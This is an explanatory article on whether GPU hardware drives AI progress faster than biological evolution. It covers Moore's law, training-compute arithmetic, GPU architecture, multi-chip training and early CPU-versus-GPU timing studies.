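# GPU hardware as a driver of AI progress, compared with the speed of biological evolution

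## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a computer chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games. Since about 2010, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have used GPUs, and more specialised chips developed from them, to train neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most other current AI systems. Several writers have compared the pace of this work with that of biological evolution. On 13 April 2023, Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of the video-game company Epic Games, wrote on Twitter that AI was doubling "much faster" than either Moore's law or evolutionary biology, to which he gave doubling times of two years and two million years. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Acceleration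 Is Not All You Need* (Bown, 2023), an essay on AI hardware, quotes Sweeney's post in full.

Sweeney's reason was that AI developers were "bootstrapping it on the back of both laws". He did not elaborate, but presumably he meant that better chips supply the computing power and that evolution had already supplied the engineers' brains. He added that if AI could speed up its own development, the result would be "a stacked exponential", meaning growth whose rate keeps rising. Bown applies the phrase to the growth in computing power that developers had put into AI since 2012. This seems to be a misreading, because developers can buy more computing power without help from AI. More important for testing the claim, Sweeney did not say what doubles in AI, or what doubles every two million years in biology.

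The physicist Stephen Hawking had drawn a similar contrast in December 2014. He told the BBC in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that AI would redesign itself ever faster, while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete". In the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, he said that computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He thought even genetic engineering would take about 18 years to benefit people. Hawking was predicting what a future AI might do, whereas Sweeney was describing growth he believed was already under way.

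The idea that machines advance faster than living things evolve is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the chapter *The Book of the Machines* presents a fictional author who contrasts the advance of machines over a few hundred years with the slow advance of animals and plants. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years and asks the reader to look at what machines have achieved in the last thousand. Butler's examples included steam engines and pocket watches. If the contrast already held for them, we learn little about GPUs in particular by finding that it holds for AI. Later writers put numbers on the comparison. For example, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the capacity of computers had grown about ten million times faster than that of evolving nervous systems.

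### Four statements that can fail separately

The full claim is that GPU hardware drives AI progress and that this progress outruns evolution. It holds only if four statements are all true:

1. Chips improved, so that one chip, or one dollar spent on chips, does more arithmetic per second than before.
2. Training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that developers spend on training one model, grew, and better chips were a substantial reason.
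3. The added compute made AI systems more capable.
4. The resulting progress is faster than biological evolution, on some measure that applies to both.

Chips can improve without giving AI researchers much more computing power. In the mid-1960s, by Moravec's account, American defence funding gave AI researchers access to computers that cost $10 million. By the early 1980s they had to use $100,000 minicomputers, and by the late 1980s, $10,000 workstations. Each dollar bought far more computing, but the money spent per machine fell just as quickly, so for three decades a typical AI program ran at about one million instructions per second. Conversely, a developer with enough money can enlarge a training run without better chips by buying more of them.

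It is harder to tell whether added compute made AI more capable, because other things changed at the same time. In *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, the journalist Will Henshall (2023) names three inputs to AI progress: compute, data and algorithms. An improvement in any of them can be mistaken for an effect of the chips. Bown is enthusiastic about Sweeney's remark but concludes that hardware is no longer the main limit on AI performance, and points instead to data supply and quality, energy efficiency and systems integration.

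Some critics of Hawking disputed where AI would end up but said little about how fast it was improving. One reply, *We won't ever be silicon slaves, insists an AI expert*, holds that computers will probably never replicate all human cognitive faculties. That could be true even if AI has improved a million times faster than brains did, since a fast process can still reach a limit. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, took a milder view, telling the BBC that developers were still a long way from having the computing power or algorithms for full AI, though he expected it within a few decades.

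### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It consists of layers of simple units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each layer passes its results to the next, which does the same with its own parameters. The last layer produces the answer, which in a language model is a probability for every word (more exactly, every fragment of a word) that could come next in a text.

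Before training, the parameters have random values and the network's answers are useless. During training, a computer runs an example through the network and measures how far the answer is from the correct one. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The computer repeats these steps over all the examples, which for a language model make up a large share of the text on the public internet. Henshall gives the example of a model that processes many sentences about baseball and so has more chances to learn that the word "run" often follows "home". Programmers write the training procedure but do not choose the final parameter values.

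More compute lets a developer use a larger network, more examples, or both. Henshall describes the first artificial neural network, the Perceptron Mark I of 1957, which had 1,000 artificial neurons and learned from six examples to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. Training it took around 700,000 operations. Training GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

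### FLOP, growth factors and doubling times

Researchers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. A unit with 1,000 inputs performs 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions for each example, so it costs roughly 2,000 FLOP each time. FLOP is an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. The usual prefixes are tera for a trillion, peta for a quadrillion and exa for a quintillion. A machine that sustained one exaFLOP/s would need about 243 days to perform the training of GPT-4. The amount of work in a training run follows from a simple product:

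training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s that each chip achieves × seconds of training

Better chips raise only the middle term. *Moore's law may be coming to an end* (Asterisk, 2023) argued that the last term, training time, had little room left to grow, because the largest language models already took months to train and companies might not find it profitable to train one for years. That leaves faster chips and more chips as the main ways to increase training compute.

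Growth in any of these quantities can be expressed as a yearly factor or as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, its doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Here T is 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months, which is also the doubling time in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The formula works in reverse as well. A doubling every two years means growth of about 41% a year, and a doubling every two million years means growth of about 0.000035% a year.

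Training compute rose by a factor of about 3 × 10^19 from the Perceptron to GPT-4, which is 65 doublings in 66 years, or roughly one a year. The recent rate is more than twice as fast. This speedup fits the account of Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, who told Henshall that researchers had long focused on new techniques and turned to larger training runs only around 2010, after seeing that bigger models did not bring the diminishing returns they had expected.

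A growth factor is also easy to confuse with a number of doublings. Bown cites a 2018 OpenAI study that found that the compute used in the largest training runs had risen more than 300,000-fold since 2012, and he adds that Moore's law would have produced only seven doublings in the same period. Seven doublings at two years each take fourteen years, but the period was a little over five years, enough for two or three doublings, or about a sixfold increase.

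### Moore's law

Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, published his observation in *Electronics* magazine in April 1965. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that Moore's graph had only four real data points, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components from 1962 to 1965. Moore projected that this yearly doubling would continue for another decade, reaching about 65,000 components per chip in 1975 (64 doubled ten times is 65,536). In 1975 he slowed the expected rate to one doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, an online history of the law, explains that his newer data included more microprocessors, which packed their components less densely than memory chips did.

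Alignment Forum's *Moore's Law* attributes Hawking's figure of 18 months to David House, an Intel executive, who was describing the overall performance of chips. Using House's figure instead of Moore's affects any comparison with AI. Over the period of OpenAI's 2018 study, a doubling every 18 months gives a 12-fold increase, according to a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. That is about twice the increase at Moore's own rate.

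Moore measured the number of components on a chip, at the chip size where each component cost least, rather than the chip's speed. His count is relevant to AI because smaller transistors let engineers fit more of them on a GPU, which can then perform more operations per second. Asterisk attributes the increase in GPU speed mainly to smaller transistors and more cores (the chip's separate processing units).

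### Natural selection

Natural selection depends on variation, inheritance and differential survival. The individuals of a species differ, and offspring inherit some of these differences from their parents. Inherited traits that help an individual raise more offspring become more common in the next generation. New variation comes from random changes in genes, which do not tend towards what the species needs.

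The process advances by one round of selection per generation, so generation time limits its speed. At 25 years per human generation, Sweeney's two million years contain 80,000 rounds. Selection also has no goal, so a larger brain spreads through a population only where its advantages outweigh its disadvantages, such as needing more food. Brains may therefore have grown slowly in some lineages because faster growth offered little advantage, and a slow rate in the fossil record may be below the fastest that selection could produce.

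### What "progress" measures

Sweeney's phrase "AI is doubling" could refer to the speed of chips, to training compute or to what AI systems can do. According to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, compared with every 5.2 months for training compute. If evolution's doubling time is two million years, as Sweeney says, chips are doubling 1.2 million times faster than evolution and training compute 4.6 million times faster. Both results support the word "millions" if his figure for evolution is sound. But a doubling every 1.7 years is barely faster than the two years of Moore's law, so AI is "much faster" than Moore's law only if "AI" means training compute, which developers can raise by spending more.

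Measured ability does not yield a ratio. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This growth is linear, so it has no constant doubling time. The scale's zero is also arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80, much as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The price users pay for an ability is another possible measure, but it has no obvious counterpart in biology. PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss suggests there's the equivalent of Moore's law for AI* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has compared the falling price of using AI with Moore's law.

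### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all four statements. Engineering analysis can explain why a GPU suits the arithmetic of a neural network, but finding out how much time the chip saves in practice requires timing the same training on different machines. Chip datasheets, prices and records of training runs show how quickly each quantity grew, but not whether growth in one caused growth in another. Statistical studies try to separate the effect of added compute from that of better algorithms, and their results depend on the equations that researchers choose to fit. Data on company spending and chip supply help to show how much of the growth came from higher spending and how much from better chips. Fossil skulls record brain sizes over millions of years but give only indirect evidence of what those brains could do. Theory can suggest why engineering moves faster than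 natural selection and which measures allow a fair comparison, but measuring the difference in speed requires data.

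## Why graphics processors suit neural networks

To draw a three-dimensional scene, a computer stores each object as a mesh of triangles and calculates where each corner falls on the screen. It writes a corner's position as four numbers and multiplies them by a matrix, a 4 × 4 table that encodes the viewer's position and angle. This takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. The computer then works out the colour of each pixel by blending light and surface patterns, which again means multiplying numbers by weights and adding the results. A 1,920 × 1,080 screen has about two million pixels, and a game may redraw it 60 times a second. Each corner's position can be calculated without the others, and most pixels without their neighbours, so the calculations can run in any order or all at once.

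A layer of a neural network involves the same multiplying and adding, with a larger matrix. The parameters of a layer with 4,096 units and 4,096 inputs per unit form a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with one row per unit. No unit needs the result of another unit in the same layer. A training program applies one layer's parameters to thousands of examples, much as a graphics program applies one matrix to thousands of corners.

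The first chip sold as a GPU was the GeForce 256 of 1999, according to Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*. NVIDIA, which made the chip, now designs most of the GPUs that AI developers use and has employed all three authors. The chip could perform only the drawing steps wired into it. Later models let programmers write their own routines for processing corners and pixels, and scientists soon used these for other purposes. Dally and colleagues report that a GeForce 6 could reach 108 gigaFLOP/s (billion FLOP per second) when an ordinary processor reached 8. To use that speed, scientists had to express their equations as instructions for drawing textured triangles.

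### One sequence or thousands

A computer's ordinary processor, the central processing unit (CPU), runs most of its software. According to NVIDIA's programming guide for its GPUs, a CPU is designed to finish one sequence of instructions, called a thread, as quickly as possible. It handles a few tens of threads at a time, while a GPU runs thousands. Each thread runs more slowly on the GPU, but the GPU does far more work in total.

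CPU designers devote many transistors to caches, which are small memories that keep recently used data nearby, and to circuits that control the order of instructions. GPU designers can devote more of them to arithmetic because a GPU handles delays differently. Fetching a number from main memory can take hundreds of clock cycles. A CPU avoids most of these waits with its caches, whereas a GPU switches to another thread whose data have already arrived. This works only if a program has many more threads than the chip has arithmetic units. In an example from NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, a program with a single thread leaves almost the whole chip idle, even if that thread performs 16,000 operations.

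A GPU also needs fewer control circuits because it issues each instruction to 32 threads at once. If the threads take different branches of a program, the GPU must run the branches in turn, leaving some of its arithmetic units idle. Software with many branches, such as a web browser, therefore runs better on a CPU. Training a neural network involves some sequential steps, since the tenth layer cannot start before the ninth has finished, and each batch of examples needs the parameters updated after the previous batch. Within a layer, however, a program can carry out millions of multiplications in parallel, with no branches.

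NVIDIA's guide describes the GPU's advantage over the CPU as holding "within a similar price and power envelope", but this is no longer true of the top GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares NVIDIA's B300 with the best server CPUs of 2025. The GPU drew 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power and cost almost five times as much. Comparing the speed of one GPU with that of one CPU therefore overstates what a buyer gains per dollar.

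### Arithmetic per byte

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. If it fetches new data while it works on the old, the time for a task is roughly

time = the larger of (FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

where memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can exchange with its main memory. Engineers call this the roofline model. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its bandwidth gives the number of FLOP it must perform on each byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. For NVIDIA's H100, a GPU from 2022, NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The speed assumes that two of every four parameters are zero, so that the chip can skip them. Without this shortcut the peak is 989 teraFLOP/s, and the H100 must do about 295 FLOP per byte.

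NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* shows how to calculate the same ratio for a task. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK FLOP, since each of the MN results needs K multiplications and about K additions. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 2(MK + KN + MN) bytes. The task's FLOP per byte are therefore

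MNK ÷ (MK + KN + MN)

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 137 billion FLOP on about 100 megabytes of data, or 1,365 FLOP per byte. An H100 at peak speed takes 0.14 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.03 milliseconds for the memory traffic, so arithmetic limits the speed. The ratio of FLOP to bytes rises with matrix size, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the width and the amount of data only with its square.

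If the second matrix is instead a single vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, the chip still has to read all the parameters in the first matrix, but it uses each of them only once, for one multiplication and one addition. The ratio falls to about 1 FLOP per byte. Memory traffic takes 10 microseconds and arithmetic takes 0.03, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. By the formula, the chip would have to multiply the matrix by about 345 vectors at once before arithmetic became the limit.

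These byte counts are minimums. A real chip has too little cache to hold whole matrices, so a program divides them into tiles and loads some numbers more than once. *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance*, an engineer's work log, reports that NVIDIA's own software loaded about 500 megabytes when multiplying 4,092-wide matrices of 32-bit numbers, although 268 would have been enough in principle.

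Graphics processors are mostly well suited to training a language model on existing text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together and use each parameter it loads thousands of times. Memory speed still limits some steps, such as replacing negative values with zero, which takes only 0.25 FLOP per byte by NVIDIA's count.

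A language model writes text one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the hardware must read all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than one H100 can hold. Two H100s together need 21 milliseconds to read the whole model, so they can produce at most about 48 tokens a second for a single user. The arithmetic for each token would take less than a tenth of a millisecond.

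Operators get around this by answering many users at once, so each parameter they load is used for many tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason services built for high volume use large batches. Reading a user's prompt is also efficient, since all its tokens are known in advance. Batch size is limited, however, because the chip must also store and reread intermediate results for every user's text.

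Slow generation also affects training. After a model has learned from existing text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the training program makes high-scoring ones more likely. In the systems that *EfficientRollout* (2026) examined, writing the answers took nearly 70% of the time on average. A chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory bandwidth would do little to speed up this stage.

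### What each redesign gained and gave up

Until 2006, GPUs had separate processors for corners and for pixels, so one group could be overloaded while the other was idle. NVIDIA's G80 chip, launched in November 2006, replaced them with a single type of programmable core. Any core could take on any step of the drawing process, which kept the load balanced, as the textbook chapter *Graphics and Computing GPUs* explains. With the chip, NVIDIA introduced CUDA, a programming language and set of tools that let scientists write ordinary calculations for a GPU without having to express them as drawing operations.

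This flexibility had drawbacks. Researchers had to rewrite single-threaded programs to run as thousands of threads. According to Dally and colleagues, the G80 also had no hardware for the 64-bit arithmetic common in science. A programmable core must also fetch and decode an instruction before it can calculate. As late as 2012, each instruction performed at most two FLOP per thread, so much of the chip's work was handling instructions.

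In 2016, NVIDIA's Pascal design added hardware for 16-bit numbers. Until then, GPUs had mostly used 32-bit numbers, which take up twice as much memory. Switching to 16 bits doubled the chip's speed, from 10.6 to 21.3 teraFLOP/s, but reduced precision and range. A standard 16-bit number has about three significant decimal digits and a maximum value of 65,504. During training, many corrections to the parameters are so small that they would round to zero, so developers do most multiplications at 16 bits but keep running totals, and usually a master copy of the parameters, at 32. A later 16-bit format, BF16, has the same range as a 32-bit number but even fewer digits than the standard 16-bit format.

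Pascal also brought high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to NVIDIA's data-centre chips. HBM is a stack of memory chips mounted beside the GPU on a shared piece of silicon. The short distance leaves room for thousands of parallel connections, many more than fit on a circuit board. The G80 had a memory bandwidth of 86 gigabytes per second, while the V100 of 2017, which used HBM, had 900. Del Sozzo and colleagues find HBM in data-centre GPUs, while desktop models still use another kind of memory because it costs less.

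The V100 was also the first GPU with tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices and add the result to a running total. A single instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third, which takes 128 FLOP, so the overhead of fetching and decoding the instruction hardly matters. Peak speed at 16 bits rose to 125 teraFLOP/s, almost six times that of Pascal a year earlier. Tensor cores only help with work that programmers can express as matrix products, and they are less efficient when the matrix dimensions don't fit the tiles the chip processes. In one of NVIDIA's examples, widening a matrix from 128 to 136 columns forces the chip to process a second tile in each row, and only 6% of that tile contains useful data.

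After 2017, chips gained speed partly by using still fewer bits. The H100 added two 8-bit formats, one with more precision and one with more range, and software that chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer. NVIDIA (2022) attributes the H100's roughly sixfold speed advantage over its predecessor, the A100, to more processor groups (a factor of 1.2), faster tensor cores (2), a higher clock speed (1.3) and the 8-bit format (2). At 16 bits, the H100 is only about three times as fast as the A100.

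NVIDIA's Blackwell chips of 2024 added 4-bit numbers. Four bits can represent only 15 different values, between −6 and +6. To make them usable, NVIDIA's NVFP4 format stores scaling factors for small groups of numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* reports that this gives accuracy close to that of 16 bits. The use of fewer bits has made manufacturers' advertised speeds hard to compare. For its newest GPU, Rubin, announced in January 2026, NVIDIA lists 35,000 teraFLOP/s for training at 4 bits but 4,000 at 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that estimates of chip progress that mix formats in this way are nearly double the true rate, and they think it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling.

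The following figures, from Dally and colleagues and NVIDIA's specifications, show how the balance between arithmetic and memory has shifted. All speeds exclude any gain from skipping zeros.

| Chip | Year | Bits per number | Peak speed (teraFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP per byte needed to stay busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G80 | 2006 | 32 | 0.35 | 0.086 | 4 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
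| A100 | 2020 | 16 | 312 | 2.0 | 153 |
| H100 | 2022 | 16 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 16 | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4 | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,823 |

*Compression Trinity* (2026), a study of ways to shrink language models, describes a widening gap between arithmetic and memory. The table shows the gap widening up to the H100. At 16 bits it then narrowed with Rubin, and it would narrow a little more with the bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second that Tom's Hardware reports in *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. At 4 bits the gap is wider than ever. A 4-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so a matrix product performs about four times as many FLOP per byte. But to keep its arithmetic units busy, Rubin needs almost nine times as many FLOP per byte at 4 bits as at 16.

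Some users have lost out from this specialisation. Rubin's listed speed for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is 33 teraFLOP/s, about the same as the H100's. Only two of the H100's 66 processor clusters can still draw images.

The last change was in the size of the chip. Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon through a mask, and the printing equipment cannot expose an area much larger than 800 square millimetres at a time. NVIDIA's largest chips had already reached about that size in 2017. After that, NVIDIA could add transistors only by making them smaller, until Blackwell joined two full-sized pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. This raised the number of transistors from 80 billion in the H100 to 208 billion. The two dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, and programmers can use them as a single GPU. Tirumala and Wong (2024), who presented the design for NVIDIA, still recommend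 making each die as large as possible, because communication within a die is faster and takes less energy than between dies.

### Sharing one training run among thousands of chips

Even the largest GPU has far too little memory to train a modern language model. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its latest correction, and twelve for a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes, the full memory of 14 H100s, not counting the memory used to process text. Engineers combine three methods of dividing the work among GPUs.

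Groups of chips can split the training data, with each group holding a complete copy of the model and processing its own share of the batch. The groups then average their corrections so that all copies stay identical. The amount of data each group exchanges depends on the number of parameters and hardly at all on the number of groups. Suppose the arithmetic for one batch takes eight seconds and the exchange takes one. With eight times as many chips, the arithmetic takes one second, but the exchange still takes one, so the run is only 4.5 times faster. Larger batches would make exchanges less frequent, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch improves the model little more than a smaller one.

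Another possibility is to split the layers. The first group of chips handles the first few layers and passes its results to the next group, as on an assembly line. The groups exchange little data, but the later ones have nothing to do at the start of a batch and the earlier ones nothing at the end. If a line has p stages and engineers cut the batch into m pieces, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

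With 8 stages and 32 pieces, the chips are idle 18% of the time. Cutting the batch into more pieces reduces the idle time but makes the matrices smaller, and GPUs process small matrices less efficiently.

Finally, engineers can split each matrix so that every chip calculates part of a layer's output, but the chips then have to combine their partial results several times per layer. A 70-billion-parameter model might have 80 layers, each 8,192 units wide. If eight H100s share this model and combine results four times per layer, each chip has to send about 9 megabytes for every token. Its share of the arithmetic takes 53 microseconds at peak speed. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between neighbouring GPUs, carries 450 gigabytes per second in each direction on the H100, so the exchange takes 20 microseconds. PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer, carries 64 gigabytes per second, so the exchange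 would take 143 microseconds, longer than the arithmetic.

For this reason, engineers usually split matrices only among chips that share a fast link, and split layers and data across the slower network between machines. These differences in speed remain large in the newest systems. A Rubin GPU can exchange 19.2 terabytes per second with its own memory, 3 with the other 71 GPUs in its cabinet and 0.45 with the rest of the data centre. Partly because of these differences, groups of linked GPUs have grown from eight in the typical A100 machine to 72. A large run can also go only as fast as its slowest part, because chips that finish a step must wait for the others before starting the next. If one chip fails, the whole run may have to restart from the last saved copy.

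### Estimating a training run

A simple rule gives the total arithmetic for training a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The program then works backwards from the error, one layer at a time. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue with the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about 2 more FLOP per parameter, for a total of about 6. This total leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes significant for very long texts. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

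Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under a third of the estimate for GPT-4. If 16,000 H100s reach 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, with the rest lost to communication, memory traffic and idle time, together they perform 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The run then takes about a million seconds, or just under 12 days. A single H100, also at 40% of its peak speed, would need about 500 years.

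The same calculation isolates the contribution of better chips. Again assuming 40% of peak, the run would take 36 days on 16,000 A100s, 91 days on as many V100s, and 90 years on as many G80s, which date from 2006. The G80s would take longer in practice, because they had far slower memory and no NVLink, and would hardly have reached 40% of their peak on such a model.

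## Timing the same training on different machines

Measuring how much time a GPU saves requires training the same network by the same method on a GPU and on a CPU. Some of the best-known early experiments did this. Others produced results only on GPUs, and their papers either took CPU figures from older papers or left them out.

### The same network on a CPU and a GPU

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, timed both kinds of chip at Stanford University. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks that learn regularities in unlabelled images. Each has a layer of visible units, which hold the image, and a layer of hidden units, with one parameter for every pair of visible and hidden units. The program calculates the hidden units from the image, reconstructs the image from them, and recalculates the hidden units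 from the reconstruction. It then adjusts the parameters to make real images more probable and reconstructions less so. Stacking several of these networks produces a deep belief network.

The GPU was an NVIDIA GTX 280, a gaming card, and the CPU was the two-core processor of the same computer. Both processed pieces of photographs in batches of 192. The CPU ran the faster of two well-optimised libraries for matrix arithmetic, and the GPU's times include moving data to and from the card. Processing one million examples took this long:

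| Visible × hidden units | Parameters (millions) | CPU (seconds) | GPU (seconds) | GPU speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 0.6 | 497 | 38.6 | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 2,987 | 184 | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 36.9 | 93,586 | 1,376 | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 | 125,381 | 1,726 | 72.6 |

Training the largest network took 29 minutes on the GPU and almost 35 hours on the CPU. The GPU was only about ten times faster for a network that divided each image into patches, because it had to multiply many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

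Raina and colleagues' timings suggest that nearly all of the increase in the GPU's speed-up, from 16 to 73, came from the CPU slowing down as the models grew. From the second row of the table to the last, the number of parameters rises 11-fold and the GPU's time 9-fold, but the CPU's time rises 42-fold. The researchers themselves credit the larger speed-ups to the GPU's efficiency with large matrices.

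Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, argued that large speed-ups often came from comparing tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. They tested the same GPU model against a four-core Intel Core i7 on 14 short programs, most of which they had tuned separately for each chip. The GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. It was slower at sorting, and almost 15 times faster at detecting collisions between objects, where it could use circuits built for drawing. None of the programs trained a neural network, but one multiplied matrices, which is most of the work in training. The GPU ran that program 3.9 times faster, at 364 gigaFLOP/s against the CPU's 94.

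Both papers used a GTX 280, so their results can be combined to estimate how much of the 73-fold speed-up came from the chip. Training a restricted Boltzmann machine takes five matrix products per batch, three to calculate the units and two to calculate the corrections. That makes 10 FLOP per parameter per example, or 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP for the largest network and a million examples. The Stanford GPU therefore ran at about 260 gigaFLOP/s, not far below the speed in Intel's test, while the Stanford CPU ran at only 3.6 gigaFLOP/s. Two cores of Intel's CPU, running Intel's code, would have reached about 47 gigaFLOP/s and finished in 2.7 hours, making the GPU only five to six times faster. The estimate is rough because the two CPUs were different models, but it suggests that most of the 73-fold gap came from software.

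The 2010 paper's authors all worked at Intel, which sold CPUs and stood to lose business to GPUs. They compared what they called Intel's latest processor with a GPU that Stanford had already used the year before. But they also left out the time needed to move data to the GPU, and this omission favoured NVIDIA. That time can be large. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, 99.5% of the time went on moving data. It matters less for training, because the parameters can stay on the card. Georgia Tech researchers had doubts too. *GPU Computing II* (Feldman, 2010) discusses their paper on the limits of GPU acceleration together with Intel's presentation.

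Intel's result did little to slow the move to GPUs, probably because a fourfold advantage was still worth having. Also, few researchers could tune CPU code as Intel's engineers did. Raina and colleagues had used a good library and still got less than a tenth of the speed their CPU could probably have reached. Their choice was between 29 minutes on a GPU and 35 hours on a CPU. A measure of what GPUs did for AI research at the time should arguably use the ratio of those times, even though it overstates the difference between the chips.

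### Records without a CPU control

In 2010, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues in Switzerland used a GPU to train plain, fully connected networks to read handwritten digits. They trained them with online backpropagation, a decades-old procedure that corrects the parameters after every example. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they report that their best network misread 35 of the 10,000 digits in the standard MNIST test set. This beat all previously published results, including those of much more complicated methods.

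They put GPUs at more than 40 times the speed of "standard microprocessors". A follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), gives a figure of more than 50. At their top speed of five billion parameter corrections a second, the 10^15 corrections for one network took at least 2.3 days, and would have taken three months on a processor 40 times slower. As with the Stanford result, slow CPU code probably explains part of the ratio. When a network learns from one example at a time, memory bandwidth should limit the training speed, and the GTX 280 had less than five times the bandwidth of Intel's Core i7.

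Ciresan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment supports this for one task, where an old algorithm beat newer ones once it had enough computing power. A CPU doing the same arithmetic would have produced much the same network, only later, so they did not need to train the network on a CPU to make that point.

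The best-known result of this kind is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. In 2012 it won the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, and its developers trained it for five to six days on two gaming GPUs, each holding half of the network.

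Krizhevsky and his co-authors did not train AlexNet on CPUs, so there is no direct comparison of training times. Whether they needed GPUs depends on which of the earlier ratios one accepts. They used two GPUs for six days, or 12 GPU-days. At Intel's ratios of about 3 for image filtering and 4 for matrix multiplication, that is 36 to 48 CPU-days, or six days on six to eight well-programmed CPUs. At Stanford's ratio of 73, a single CPU would have needed 2.4 years. A university group could have found eight CPUs, but writing code that used them fully would have been hard. GPUs made AlexNet cheap and convenient to train, but it remains unclear whether it could have been trained without them.

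*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) came closer to a comparison. Google had trained a network with more than a billion parameters in a few days on 1,000 machines containing 16,000 CPU cores. The Stanford group trained a similar network in a couple of days on three servers with four gaming GPUs each. Stanford's network learned from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images, and its best face-detecting unit distinguished faces from other pictures with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost at about $1 million for Google's system and $20,000 for Stanford's.

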